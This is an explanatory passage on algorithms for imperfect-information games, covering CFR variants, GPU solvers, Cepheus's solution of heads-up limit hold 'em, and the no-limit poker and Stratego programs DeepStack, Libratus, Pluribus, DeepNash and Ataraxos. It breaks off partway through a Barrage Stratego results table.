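CFR+ does badly when a player's early mistake loses a very large amount. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a player choosing among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first pass the player chooses all three equally often and loses about 333,333 on average. This gives the first two actions starting regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. The small difference between them grows very slowly, so CFR+ takes 471,407 passes before it always chooses the best action.

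Brown and Sandholm's *linear CFR* gives later passes more weight in both the regrets and the average, and needs only 970 passes in this example. Their *discounted CFR* shrinks the old regrets on every pass *t*, multiplying positive totals by *t*^1.5/(*t*^1.5 + 1) and negative ones by 1/2. It weights pass *t* by about *t*² in the average. Discounted CFR beat CFR+ in every game they tested, including parts of no-limit hold 'em. They chose these numbers by experiment and found that the best settings varied from game to game.

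*Predictive CFR+*, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm published in 2021, uses the latest regrets as a prediction of the regrets on the next pass. It adds them a second time before computing the probabilities for the next strategy.

Li and Huang ran the four methods for 1,000 passes on twelve games, with the players updating in turn. For five of these games, the table shows how many times lower each method's exploitability was than ordinary CFR's.

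| Game | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's game | 7 | 3 | 28,000 |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game, with five cards | 37 | 53 | 230 |
| Battleship, small version | 5 | 5 | 18,000 |
| No-limit hold 'em, last betting round | 9 | 63 | 10 |
| No-limit hold 'em, last two betting rounds | 56 | 194 | 53 |

Predictive CFR+ did best on six of the twelve games and discounted CFR on the other six. Discounted CFR did better on the hold 'em endgames, where predictive CFR+ did about as well as plain CFR+. Updating the players' strategies in turn helped in 44 of 48 comparisons. It takes about twice as much computation per pass, but when Li and Huang accounted for that, it still did better in 41.

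*IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) presents a predictive variant whose total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The error of its average strategy therefore shrinks as 1/*T* instead of 1/√*T*. The best of its current strategies also provably approaches an equilibrium, even if the players update in turn. The hold 'em team had seen CFR+ do something close to this but had no proof, though the new theorem covers a different algorithm.

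### CFR on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) can perform thousands of simple calculations at once, but CFR does not suit them naturally, because following a game tree takes many small steps that depend on each other. The 2015 hold 'em computation used ordinary processors.

*GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim, 2024) rewrote the method as matrix calculations that handle many information sets together. The program was compared on 20 games with the C++ version in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games and algorithms. It was up to 204 times faster on large games but up to 85 times slower on small ones. *Solving Pasur Using GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Baghal, 2025) applied GPUs to the card game Pasur. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) processed a whole level of the game tree at a time.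 In tests on seven games, its program was up to 3,413 times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ version and up to 18,889 times faster than OpenSpiel's Python version.

OpenSpiel is easy to beat on speed because its developers wrote it to be readable and to support many games. Li and Huang made stricter comparisons. Their program works out a game's sequence of calculations once, in advance, and the GPU repeats it with new numbers on every pass. On eight games, including Kuhn's game, Leduc hold 'em, liar's dice, Battleship and two no-limit hold 'em endgames, it ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program on the same GPU. On the four games with the most information sets, it ran 14 to 258 times faster than LiteEFG, a fast library for ordinary processors.

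Li and Huang write that earlier GPU programs lost to good code on ordinary processors. Their own measurements are more favorable to Kim and Sandholm's GPU program, which beat LiteEFG on four of the eight games but lost on all eight to Li and Huang's code for an ordinary processor. On a much larger no-limit endgame with 36 million states, Kim and Sandholm's program took 11.8 seconds for 1,000 passes, while Li and Huang's took 13.9. A GPU doesn't help with Kuhn's game, where LiteEFG completes a pass in eight millionths of a second, 14 times faster than Li and Huang's GPU program.

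These programs save time but not memory. Kim and Sandholm note that their method does not necessarily make larger games solvable. Of Li and Huang's eight games, the one with the most information sets has about 276,000, and limit hold 'em has about 50 million times as many.

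## The 2015 solution of heads-up limit hold 'em

The largest simplified version of limit hold 'em solved by 2012 had 38 billion information sets. The full game has about 360 times as many, even after merging those equivalent by symmetry. Bowling, Burch and Johanson of the University of Alberta and Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland, solved the full game almost perfectly with CFR+. Their program, Cepheus, plays this solution.

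The two players take turns as dealer. Before each hand, the dealer puts in a small blind and the other player puts in a big blind twice as large. The dealer acts first in the opening round of betting and last in the other three, which helps because the other player has to commit first in those rounds. Every bet or raise is one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two. The big blind counts as the first of the four bets allowed in the opening round.

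### Polaris against the professionals

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the checkers project, also started Alberta's poker group in 1995, according to a January 2015 article on MacSurfer. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker* dates the group's first program, Loki, to 1997. PsOpti1 followed in 2003. In 2006 researchers started the Annual Computer Poker Competition with limit hold 'em as its first event, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up the game. Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016) counts 45 events by 2014, of which Alberta won 26 and came second or third in 17.

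In July 2007 the group's program Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in Vancouver. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers used *duplicate* deals. Laak and Eslami played separate copies of Polaris in separate rooms, and each held the cards that Polaris held against the other. Their combined result was the team score. They played four matches of 500 hands in each room, and a difference of 25 big blinds or less counted as a draw. Polaris drew one match, won one and lost two.

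The rematch took place in July 2008, with two matches online and four in Las Vegas. Polaris faced seven players, most of them specialists in two-player limit hold 'em, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best in the world. It won three matches, lost two and drew one. Bowling and his colleagues call this the first meaningful match a program won against professional poker players.

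The scores in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) show how much luck the duplicate deals removed. In one match, Mark Newhouse won 251.5 big blinds from Polaris, the best individual result of any human. IJay Palansky, who held the cards that Polaris had held against Newhouse, lost 307.5, so Polaris won the match by 56.

Plenty of luck remained. Johanson puts the standard deviation of a duplicate deal, averaged over the two rooms, at about 1.8 big blinds. Over 500 deals, two equally good sides would typically finish about 80 big blinds apart in team score, so they would draw only about one match in four. Polaris finished about 40 big blinds behind in 2007, much less than chance alone would typically produce over four matches. In 2008 it finished 195 ahead, and a side no better than its opponents would do at least that well about one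 time in six.

Johanson later reanalyzed the matches with two corrections for luck. One compares each player's bets with those of a standard strategy holding the same cards, so that a lucky card does not count as skill. The other uses the researchers' knowledge of Polaris's whole strategy to work out, for each hand, how Polaris would have done with all the other cards it would have played the same way. Together they cut the standard deviation to about 0.65 big blinds.

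| Match | Human players | Polaris's actual result (mbb/g) | Corrected for luck (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | Laak, Eslami | +7 | +47 |
| 2007, second | Laak, Eslami | +91 | +62 |
| 2007, third | Laak, Eslami | −82 | +32 |
| 2007, fourth | Laak, Eslami | −57 | +65 |
| 2008, first online | Hawrilenko, Palansky | −25 | No data |
| 2008, second online | Grudzien, Hendon | +120 | +63 |
| 2008, first in Las Vegas | Grudzien, Hendon | +5 | −4 |
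| 2008, second in Las Vegas | McRoberts, Acosta | −50 | +32 |
| 2008, third in Las Vegas | Newhouse, Palansky | +56 | +88 |
| 2008, fourth in Las Vegas | Hawrilenko, Palansky | +89 | +127 |

The corrected results average about 50 mbb/g in 2007 and 60 in 2008, each roughly four times the remaining standard error, so Polaris was probably better than its opponents even in 2007, when it lost. This evidence is much stronger than the official scores, though it covers only nine players and a member of the team did the analysis. Bowling said in 2015 that computers had been ahead of humans since these matches, but not all poker players accepted this.

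### Three failed attempts and two new ideas

Polaris could beat professionals but was far from perfect. An opponent who knew the 2008 version's strategy and played perfectly against it could have won 235 mbb/g. Bowling already thought perfect play was possible in principle, saying in the University of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008) that with enough computing power a program could reach the point where it would not lose money over a long enough match.

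Johanson describes three attempts to solve the game. The group first hoped that a large and accurate enough abstraction would bring exploitability close to zero, but more detailed abstractions did not reliably produce less exploitable strategies. It then developed a method that finds the least exploitable strategy an abstraction allows. This method reduced exploitability to 37 mbb/g in 2012, but the trend suggested that reaching 1 mbb/g would take an abstraction as large as the game itself. Burch then found a way to solve the game in separate pieces, which needed far less memory but too much computing time.

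Tammelin made the solution possible by contributing CFR+, which needs far fewer passes than earlier versions of CFR, and a way to compress the numbers it has to store. Even Schaeffer had not thought that the group's algorithm could solve poker. Marginal Revolution's *Have game theorists plus computers cracked the game of poker?* (2015) quotes Eric Jackson, a computer-poker researcher in California, who expected other experts to be surprised that anyone had solved such a big game so soon.

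Storage was a serious problem. At four bytes per number, CFR's regret and strategy totals for limit hold 'em would take up 262 terabytes. (Johanson's thesis gives 523, which would fit eight bytes per number.)

Tammelin's compression first multiplies each number by a scaling factor and drops the fraction. It then sorts the hands so that similar ones sit together, predicts each number from earlier ones and stores only the errors. If four neighboring hands have regrets of 412, 415, 413 and 416, for example, a simple version would store 412 followed by +3, −2 and +3, small numbers that take up little space. CFR+ suits this approach because it goes through all the numbers in order.

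Cutting off too much makes the solution less accurate. When Tammelin and colleagues tried 11 scaling factors on Rhode Island hold 'em, four were too coarse to reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 passes. Johanson had to find a setting for the full game that was accurate enough and still fit on the available disks.

Compression shrank the regrets by a factor of about 13, to just under 11 terabytes, and the strategy totals by a factor of about 28, to 6 terabytes. The team later discarded the strategy totals because it used the current strategy instead of the average. The reduction from 262 terabytes to 11 therefore came partly from compression and partly from keeping only half the numbers.

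### The computation

The team divided the game after the second round of betting. The first round can end in seven ways without a fold and the second in nine, which gives 63 betting sequences. There are 1,755 essentially different sets of three shared cards, so the game splits into 63 × 1,755 = 110,565 subgames. One computer handled the first two rounds, and 199 others shared the subgames, about 556 each.

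On every pass, the first computer sent out the probability that each player would reach each subgame with each possible pair of cards. The computer responsible for a subgame read its regrets from disk, decompressed them a little at a time, updated them and saved them. It then sent back the value of each pair of cards, which the first computer used to update the regrets for the early rounds. Only about two gigabytes crossed the network on each pass. The compressed regrets took up about 55 gigabytes per computer. Each computer had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the regrets were kept on disk, but reading them from there added only about 5 percent to the running time.

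The team ran 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, averaging 61 minutes per pass. They used 4,800 processor cores for a total of 900 core-years, and some of that time went into computing the average strategy, which they later discarded. The University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold 'em* (2015) describes the training as equivalent to more than a billion billion hands of self-play, though CFR+ did not deal these hands one by one.

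The program's name, Cepheus, is an astronomical joke. Around the year 3000, a star in that constellation will replace Polaris as the pole star.

### How close is "essentially" solved?

The team calculated that the best possible opponent would win 0.986 mbb/g from Cepheus on average, about one big blind for every five hours of fast play. They had tested their exploitability calculator on small games and on simple hold 'em strategies whose exploitability they could work out independently.

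To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds. The average result over *n* hands has a standard deviation of 5/√*n*, which is 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/g, over a lifetime of play. A normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its average one time in 20, and 1.64 × 0.64 = 1.05 mbb/g. If a strategy's exploitability is 1.05 mbb/g, even a perfect opponent has a one in 20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. The team rounded this to 1 mbb/g and called the game essentially solved when exploitability is below that level.

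Cepheus narrowly passes. Its perfect opponent would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead after a lifetime, with a standard deviation of 39,000, and would still be behind about 6 percent of the time. In nearly half of such lifetimes, however, the opponent's lead would be statistically significant by the usual test. Detecting the flaw in Cepheus's play 95 percent of the time would take about 280 million hands, or four and a half lifetimes.

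The threshold is a convention, and other reasonable choices would change the conclusion. If two perfect opponents each played for a lifetime with duplicate deals, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 0.38 mbb/g, and Cepheus would not meet it. But no human could play the best counter-strategy, because it depends on details of a strategy that takes terabytes to store. A person who fell short of that counter-strategy by even 1 mbb/g would gain nothing from Cepheus's mistakes.

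Burch defended the threshold in Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker*. He said the results of single hands vary so much that a human lifetime of play is unlikely to reveal such a small weakness, whereas earlier programs had no guarantee against an opponent who found the right way to play against them. Bowling and colleagues also point out that the value of a poker game is an average, usually not a whole number, so researchers often have to approximate it. Any claim to have solved such a game should therefore include the size of the error. The checkers proof has no such error because the game is exactly a draw.

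Outside researchers accepted the result. Jackson said the strategy was so close to perfect "as to render pointless further work on this game". Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, whose group competed with Alberta's, called the result a significant milestone (Spice, 2015, *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning*).

### The dealer's edge, limping and capping

The solution also proves that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average when it deals and loses at most 89.7 mbb/g when the opponent deals. The dealer's advantage is therefore between these two figures, or about one big blind for every 11 hands dealt. The gap between them is twice the exploitability of Cepheus because it includes the program's errors in both positions.

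Players had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever *limp*, meaning call instead of raise as the first action of the hand. The usual argument against limping is that a raise may make the opponent fold at once. Cepheus limps 0.06 percent of the time, and no more than 0.5 percent with any particular hand. In Koebler's *This Robot Is the Best Limit Texas Hold'Em Player in the World*, Burch says that the correct play is to fold or raise and never to call. That goes slightly further than the result, which shows that a dealer can play almost perfectly with practically no limping. A game can have many equilibria, and others may include more limping.

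Some of its other tendencies go against expert practice. Strong human players often *cap* the first round of betting when they are the dealer, which means they make the last raise the rules allow. Cepheus almost never does. It caps less than 0.01 percent of the time with a pair of aces, the best starting hand, and most often with a pair of twos, at 0.06 percent. When the opponent deals, Cepheus folds fewer hands than most people and re-raises more often with low pairs such as threes and fours.

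These rules are easy to follow, but much of the strategy is not. Tim Reiff, a former professional who writes poker programs, told Card Player that a player can look up how often Cepheus bets in a given spot but cannot memorize all the percentages, which come without explanation.

### Games against the public

After the announcement in January 2015, anyone could play Cepheus for free on the group's website, in matches of 100 games. Over about two years, people using 39,564 usernames played 3,564,094 games. Cepheus won 169.9 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 5.2.

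This average is weak evidence of how Cepheus would do against strong players. Visitors started 98,040 matches but finished only 20,374, and about one username in five completed a match. Many visitors were probably just trying out the program.

For a better comparison, Bowling and colleagues kept only the 821 usernames with at least 500 games, which accounted for about half of all the games. Many of the players with the best results had been lucky, so the researchers used half of each player's games for ranking and the other half for testing. Of every four games, two went to each half, one in each position. The researchers sorted the players into five equal tiers by their ranking games and measured how Cepheus did against each tier in the test games.

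| Tier, by results in the ranking games | Cepheus's win rate in the test games (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 225 |
| Second fifth | 195 |
| Middle fifth | 119 |
| Fourth fifth | 106 |
| Top fifth | 87 |

Professionals often aim to win 50 mbb/g from weaker players, so 87 is a large margin. The split keeps luck in the ranking games out of the measured win rates, but it does not sort the players accurately. With an average of about 1,075 ranking games per player, luck alone typically shifts a player's average by about 150 mbb/g, more than the difference between the top and bottom tiers. The top fifth must therefore include many ordinary players who were lucky, and the actual best fifth probably lost less than 87 mbb/g.

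Quitting causes an error in the other direction. Suppose two equally good players try the site. One loses heavily in the first 200 games and leaves, while the other wins and stays. Only the second reaches 500 games, and that player's lucky early games count in both halves of the record. The 821 usernames may therefore include too many players who had a good start, which would make Cepheus look weaker than it was.

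The players had no money at stake, and the team did not know which of them, if any, were professionals. These games are good evidence that Cepheus beats regular visitors to a poker website. The main evidence that it is superhuman is its low exploitability, since no human can beat it by more than 0.986 mbb/g in the long run. A professional would have to play almost perfectly to come close to breaking even.

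### Winning the most from weak players

David Sklansky, a professional player and author, objected that Cepheus might beat a beginner but a professional like him would "destroy that beginner to a greater degree". Reiff agreed that humans should probably focus on exploiting their opponents' mistakes.

Burch conceded the point to Koebler. He said he was very bad at poker and that a professional might well win more from him than Cepheus would. A professional can adjust to his mistakes, at the risk of misjudging them, while Cepheus plays everyone with the same strategy, which is meant to hold up against good opponents.

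Cepheus's games against older programs suggest how much this caution can reduce its winnings. It won about 22 mbb/g from the 2008 version of Polaris, less than a tenth of the 235 mbb/g that the best counter-strategy would have won. But a player can find that counter-strategy only by knowing how Polaris plays, and it might lose heavily to another opponent.

Polaris sometimes tried to exploit people. Its only win in 2007 came with a deliberately aggressive strategy that was not an approximate equilibrium. Laak and Eslami found it much harder to play against than the near-equilibrium strategy used in the first and last matches, even though that strategy had an abstraction four times as large. Johanson's luck-corrected figures do not confirm their impression. The aggressive strategy earned 62 mbb/g, while the near-equilibrium strategy earned 47 in the first match and 65 in the last.

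Sklansky's objection does not affect whether the game is solved, because a weak solution only has to secure the game's value.

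## No-limit poker, Stratego and other hidden-information games since 2015

No-limit hold 'em has the same cards and betting rounds as limit hold 'em, but a player may bet any whole number of chips up to all they have. In the version researchers use, both players start each hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. This version has more than 10^160 decision points, about 10^147 times as many as Cepheus had to handle. One CFR+ pass through limit hold 'em took 4,800 processor cores an hour, so even one pass through the no-limit game is infeasible.

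Until 2017, the best no-limit programs solved a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction, with about 10^14 decision points, and rounded the opponent's bets to sizes in that version. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 mbb/g. Two research groups then built programs that beat professionals by working out much of their strategy during play, though neither group solved the game.

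### Solving part of a game again

A chess program can search from the current position without using the earlier moves, but in poker the right strategy for the rest of a hand also depends on what the opponent could have earned by acting differently earlier. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with another coin game.

A tossed coin lands heads or tails, and only Ann sees which. She can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails. If she doesn't sell it, Ben guesses the side, and she loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong.

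Suppose Ann doesn't sell, and Ben guesses heads with probability *h*. Ann then earns 1 − 2*h* on average if the coin is heads and 2*h* − 1 if it is tails. Ben wants neither figure to be higher than what she would have got by selling:

1 − 2*h* ≤ 0.5 and 2*h* − 1 ≤ −0.5

The first condition requires *h* to be at least 1/4 and the second at most 1/4, so Ben should guess heads exactly one time in four. If tails sold for a profit instead, he should guess heads three times in four, even though the guessing game would be the same.

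A simpler approach is to assume the opponent has followed some expected strategy so far. If Ben expects Ann to keep three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails, he expects heads 60 percent of the time when he has to guess, so he always guesses heads. Ann can then average a profit of 75 cents by selling every heads and keeping every tails. Brown and Sandholm call this approach unsafe. In the safe version, the program solves a modified game in which the opponent can decline to continue with any hand and take what that hand was already worth, so the new strategy can't make any of the opponent's hands more valuable. Burch's method for solving limit hold 'em in pieces used the same idea.

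In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm started from a rough strategy and solved the last betting round again in three poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in mbb/g.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough strategy only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
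| Unsafe re-solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe re-solving worked best in one game and did very badly in another, while safe re-solving cut exploitability by at least a factor of four in all three games. Re-solving also handles bets that are missing from the abstraction. In another small game, rounding such a bet left the program exploitable for 1,465 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), and safe re-solving with the actual bet reduced this to 119 mbb/g.

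### DeepStack and Libratus

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program by researchers in Alberta and Prague that never stores a complete strategy. It keeps two lists during a hand. One is its own *range*, the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards given its actions so far. In Kuhn's game, if Ann always bets with a 3 and bluffs with a 1 one time in three, her range after a bet is three-quarters 3s and one-quarter 1s. The other list limits how much the opponent may earn from this point on with each pair of cards they might hold.

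Each time DeepStack has to act, it uses CFR to solve the next part of the game within those limits. It picks an action at random according to the resulting probabilities, then throws the strategy away. It updates both lists after its own actions and after new shared cards. The opponent's actions require no update, so DeepStack can respond to a bet of any size without rounding it.

Solving all the way to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. The network takes the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and gives a value for every hand that either player might hold. It can't give one number for each position, as AlphaGo's value network does, because a poker position has no value of its own. The researchers solved 10 million random situations with four shared cards and trained one network on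 them. They then used that network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards and trained a second network on those.

Looking four actions ahead reduces the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet, and betting everything. This leaves about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card can handle in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's errors are smaller than ε and CFR makes *T* passes, exploitability is below

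*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. Leaving out most of the bet sizes breaks the conditions of the theorem, so it doesn't cover the program that played the matches.

Before the match, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus computed a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. The blueprint was detailed enough to play from in the first two betting rounds, where it treated every hand separately and included many bet sizes. For the last round it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups, which was too coarse to play from. From the third round on, Libratus therefore solved the rest of the game again without grouping hands, and repeated this whenever the opponent bet an amount not included in its current solution.

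Every night of the match, Libratus computed responses to some of the first-round bet sizes its opponents had used most. The professionals were looking for weaknesses in its strategy, and the new responses fixed the ones they found.

Re-solving improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/g (margin of error 15), while the full Libratus won by 63 mbb/g (margin of error 28).

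| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Match | November–December 2016 | January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold 'em |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Win rate | 492 mbb/g | 147 mbb/g |
| Statistical significance | More than 4 standard deviations from zero | *p* = 0.0002 |

Libratus has a stronger claim to be superhuman than DeepStack, although DeepStack won by a larger margin. The International Federation of Poker recruited DeepStack's opponents from players who described themselves as professionals. The organizers asked each to play 3,000 hands and offered prizes only to the top three, and only 11 players finished. As a group, the professionals lost about two-thirds as fast as a player who folds every hand, which loses 750 mbb/g. Many of them were probably not used to the two-player game or not trying very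 hard.

The 11 who finished did somewhat better, losing 394 mbb/g after a correction for luck. The correction reduced the standard deviation by 85 percent, which made each hand as informative as about 44 uncorrected ones. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The other lost an estimated 70 mbb/g, which could have been luck. This is convincing evidence that DeepStack could beat professionals, but not that it could beat the best of them.

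Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou over 20 days and beat each of them. The four players shared $200,000, and most of it depended on how well each did compared with the others, so they had good reason to try. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives the result as 147 mbb/g with a margin of error of 77. The margin of error and the *p*-value treat the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play from day to day. But the winning margin is nearly four standard errors, so a modest correction would not matter much.

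Programs have beaten professionals at no-limit hold 'em, but the game is not solved, and it is too large for anyone to compute a strategy's exact exploitability. Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent, which had won more than 3,000 mbb/g from older programs, lost more than 350 mbb/g to DeepStack. That result rules out one kind of weakness but puts no upper limit on how much a better opponent could win. No such limit is known for Libratus either, whereas Cepheus, which plays heads-up limit hold 'em, is known to lose at most 0.986 mbb/g on average.

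### The same strength for less computing

DeepStack needed more than a million core-hours of computing, and Libratus needed millions. In 2018, Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos found a method that looks only part of the way ahead and needs less computing.

Suppose Ann secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and then Ben chooses. If Ann's program looks one move ahead and assumes that Ben will play his equilibrium strategy, all three of her choices are worth zero, so the program may have her always choose rock. Ben would then switch to paper. The new method lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, so a predictable plan no longer looks safe. In the second betting round of hold 'em, the poker program let the opponent choose among four strategies, which were the opponent's blueprint strategy and three variants that fold more, call more or raise more.

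Modicum, a poker program by Brown and colleagues, took 700 core-hours to prepare and ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It beat two leading programs, Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 mbb/g and Slumbot by 11 ± 9 mbb/g. Its developers thought it was probably weaker than Libratus.

### Six players

An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game if the players alternate positions, but it can in a game with three players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three choose at random with equal probability, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if Ben and Carl both always choose heads, even without agreeing to, and Ann keeps choosing at random, she differs from them half the time and loses a dollar per round on average.

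Players can also go wrong by choosing different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes a game in which several players each pick a point on a ring, aiming to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium separately and picks a point from it, their points will probably not be evenly spaced. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

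No efficient method is known for finding equilibria in games with more than two players, and CFR is not guaranteed to approach one. Brown and Sandholm therefore built Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold 'em, with the practical goal of consistently beating strong professionals. Pluribus computed its blueprint by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud computing prices. It followed the blueprint in the first betting round, then mostly searched a limited distance ahead, as Modicum did.

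Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments with Pluribus. In the first, 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played 10,000 hands against the program, five at a time. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives Pluribus's win rates as 48 mbb/g in the first format and 32 in the second, where its rate against Ferguson was 25.

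After a correction for luck, the standard errors were about 25 mbb/g in the first experiment and 15 in the second. A program no better than its opponents would do that well by chance about 3 percent of the time in the first and 2 percent in the second. Pluribus was probably better than the professionals, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. Six-player hold 'em is not solved either, and it isn't obvious what solving it would mean, since playing an equilibrium strategy would not protect a player from losing.

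### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board. When one piece attacks another, both players see what the pieces are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

In Stratego, one player's pieces can be arranged in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. An opponent in hold 'em can have only 1,326 pairs of cards, so DeepStack can keep a value for each. No computer could store such a list for Stratego, so the poker methods could not be used there unchanged.

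DeepMind's DeepNash did without search. In Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the main problem is that simple self-play tends to go around in circles, as Ann and Ben's strategies did when they learned the covered coin game. DeepNash's training discourages this by comparing the current strategy with a reference strategy. If the current strategy chooses an action with probability *p* and the reference chooses it with probability *p*₀, the training program subtracts

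η ln(*p*/*p*₀)

from the player's reward and adds the same amount to the opponent's. The constant η sets the size of the penalty. In theory, both strategies then settle down, though not at an equilibrium of the real game. They become the new reference and the process starts again. Repeating it leads to an equilibrium, although the proof does not cover the large neural network that DeepNash used as an approximation.

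In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online games site Gravon and came third in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues give several reasons to discount this result. Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep attacking it. DeepNash played at an expert but not superhuman level at the 2023 world championship, where it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

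### How Ataraxos works

Sokota and colleagues released their Stratego program, Ataraxos, in November 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. It has three parts.

The first is a *policy–value network*, which gives a probability for each possible action and predicts the result of the game. For Stratego the researchers used two of these networks, one to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both started from random play and learned by self-play. As in DeepNash, a penalty keeps the strategy from changing too abruptly, but here it pulls the strategy toward random play. The penalty and the size of each change shrink during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable and stopped learning.

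The second part is a *belief network*, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on self-play games, where the identities of those pieces were known. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can produce likely arrangements without listing all 10^33.

The third part is the search. Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of likely arrangements from the belief network. It tries each candidate move on them, continues the games for up to 40 moves with the move network playing both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did well, without departing too far from the move network's original choices, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. The search took an average of 1.26 seconds per move in its main match.

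The researchers measured how much the parts contributed by changing the search and rating the resulting programs.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs based on a randomly moving opponent | 2148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

Most of the program's strength comes from the network. The full search adds 123 points, enough to score about 67 percent against the network alone. Without the penalty, search makes the program much worse, because it finds moves that work only against an opponent that plays like the move network.

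Training Ataraxos's networks took 16 high-end graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at the same year's prices. The difference comes partly from cheaper computing and partly from the number of self-play games needed, which was about 160 million for Ataraxos and 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

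### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one, drew four and lost 15. A player only as good as Niemeijer would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 tries.

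The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could study the program during the match. But this should have helped him, since he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. A more serious limitation is that the match tested Ataraxos against only one top player. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the event. These opponents had a wider range of playing styles, but not all were elite players. The researchers also wanted to play Ataraxos against DeepNash, but DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

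Together these results are good evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman, but little evidence of how close it is to perfect play. Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program to look for it over many games, and 20 games against one expert are a much less thorough search. Programs have beaten experts at both Stratego and no-limit hold 'em, but neither game has been solved.

### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

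The researchers used the same methods for three other games. Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces. Its games are shorter and depend more on luck, so each series had 50.

| Opponent (world rank) | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
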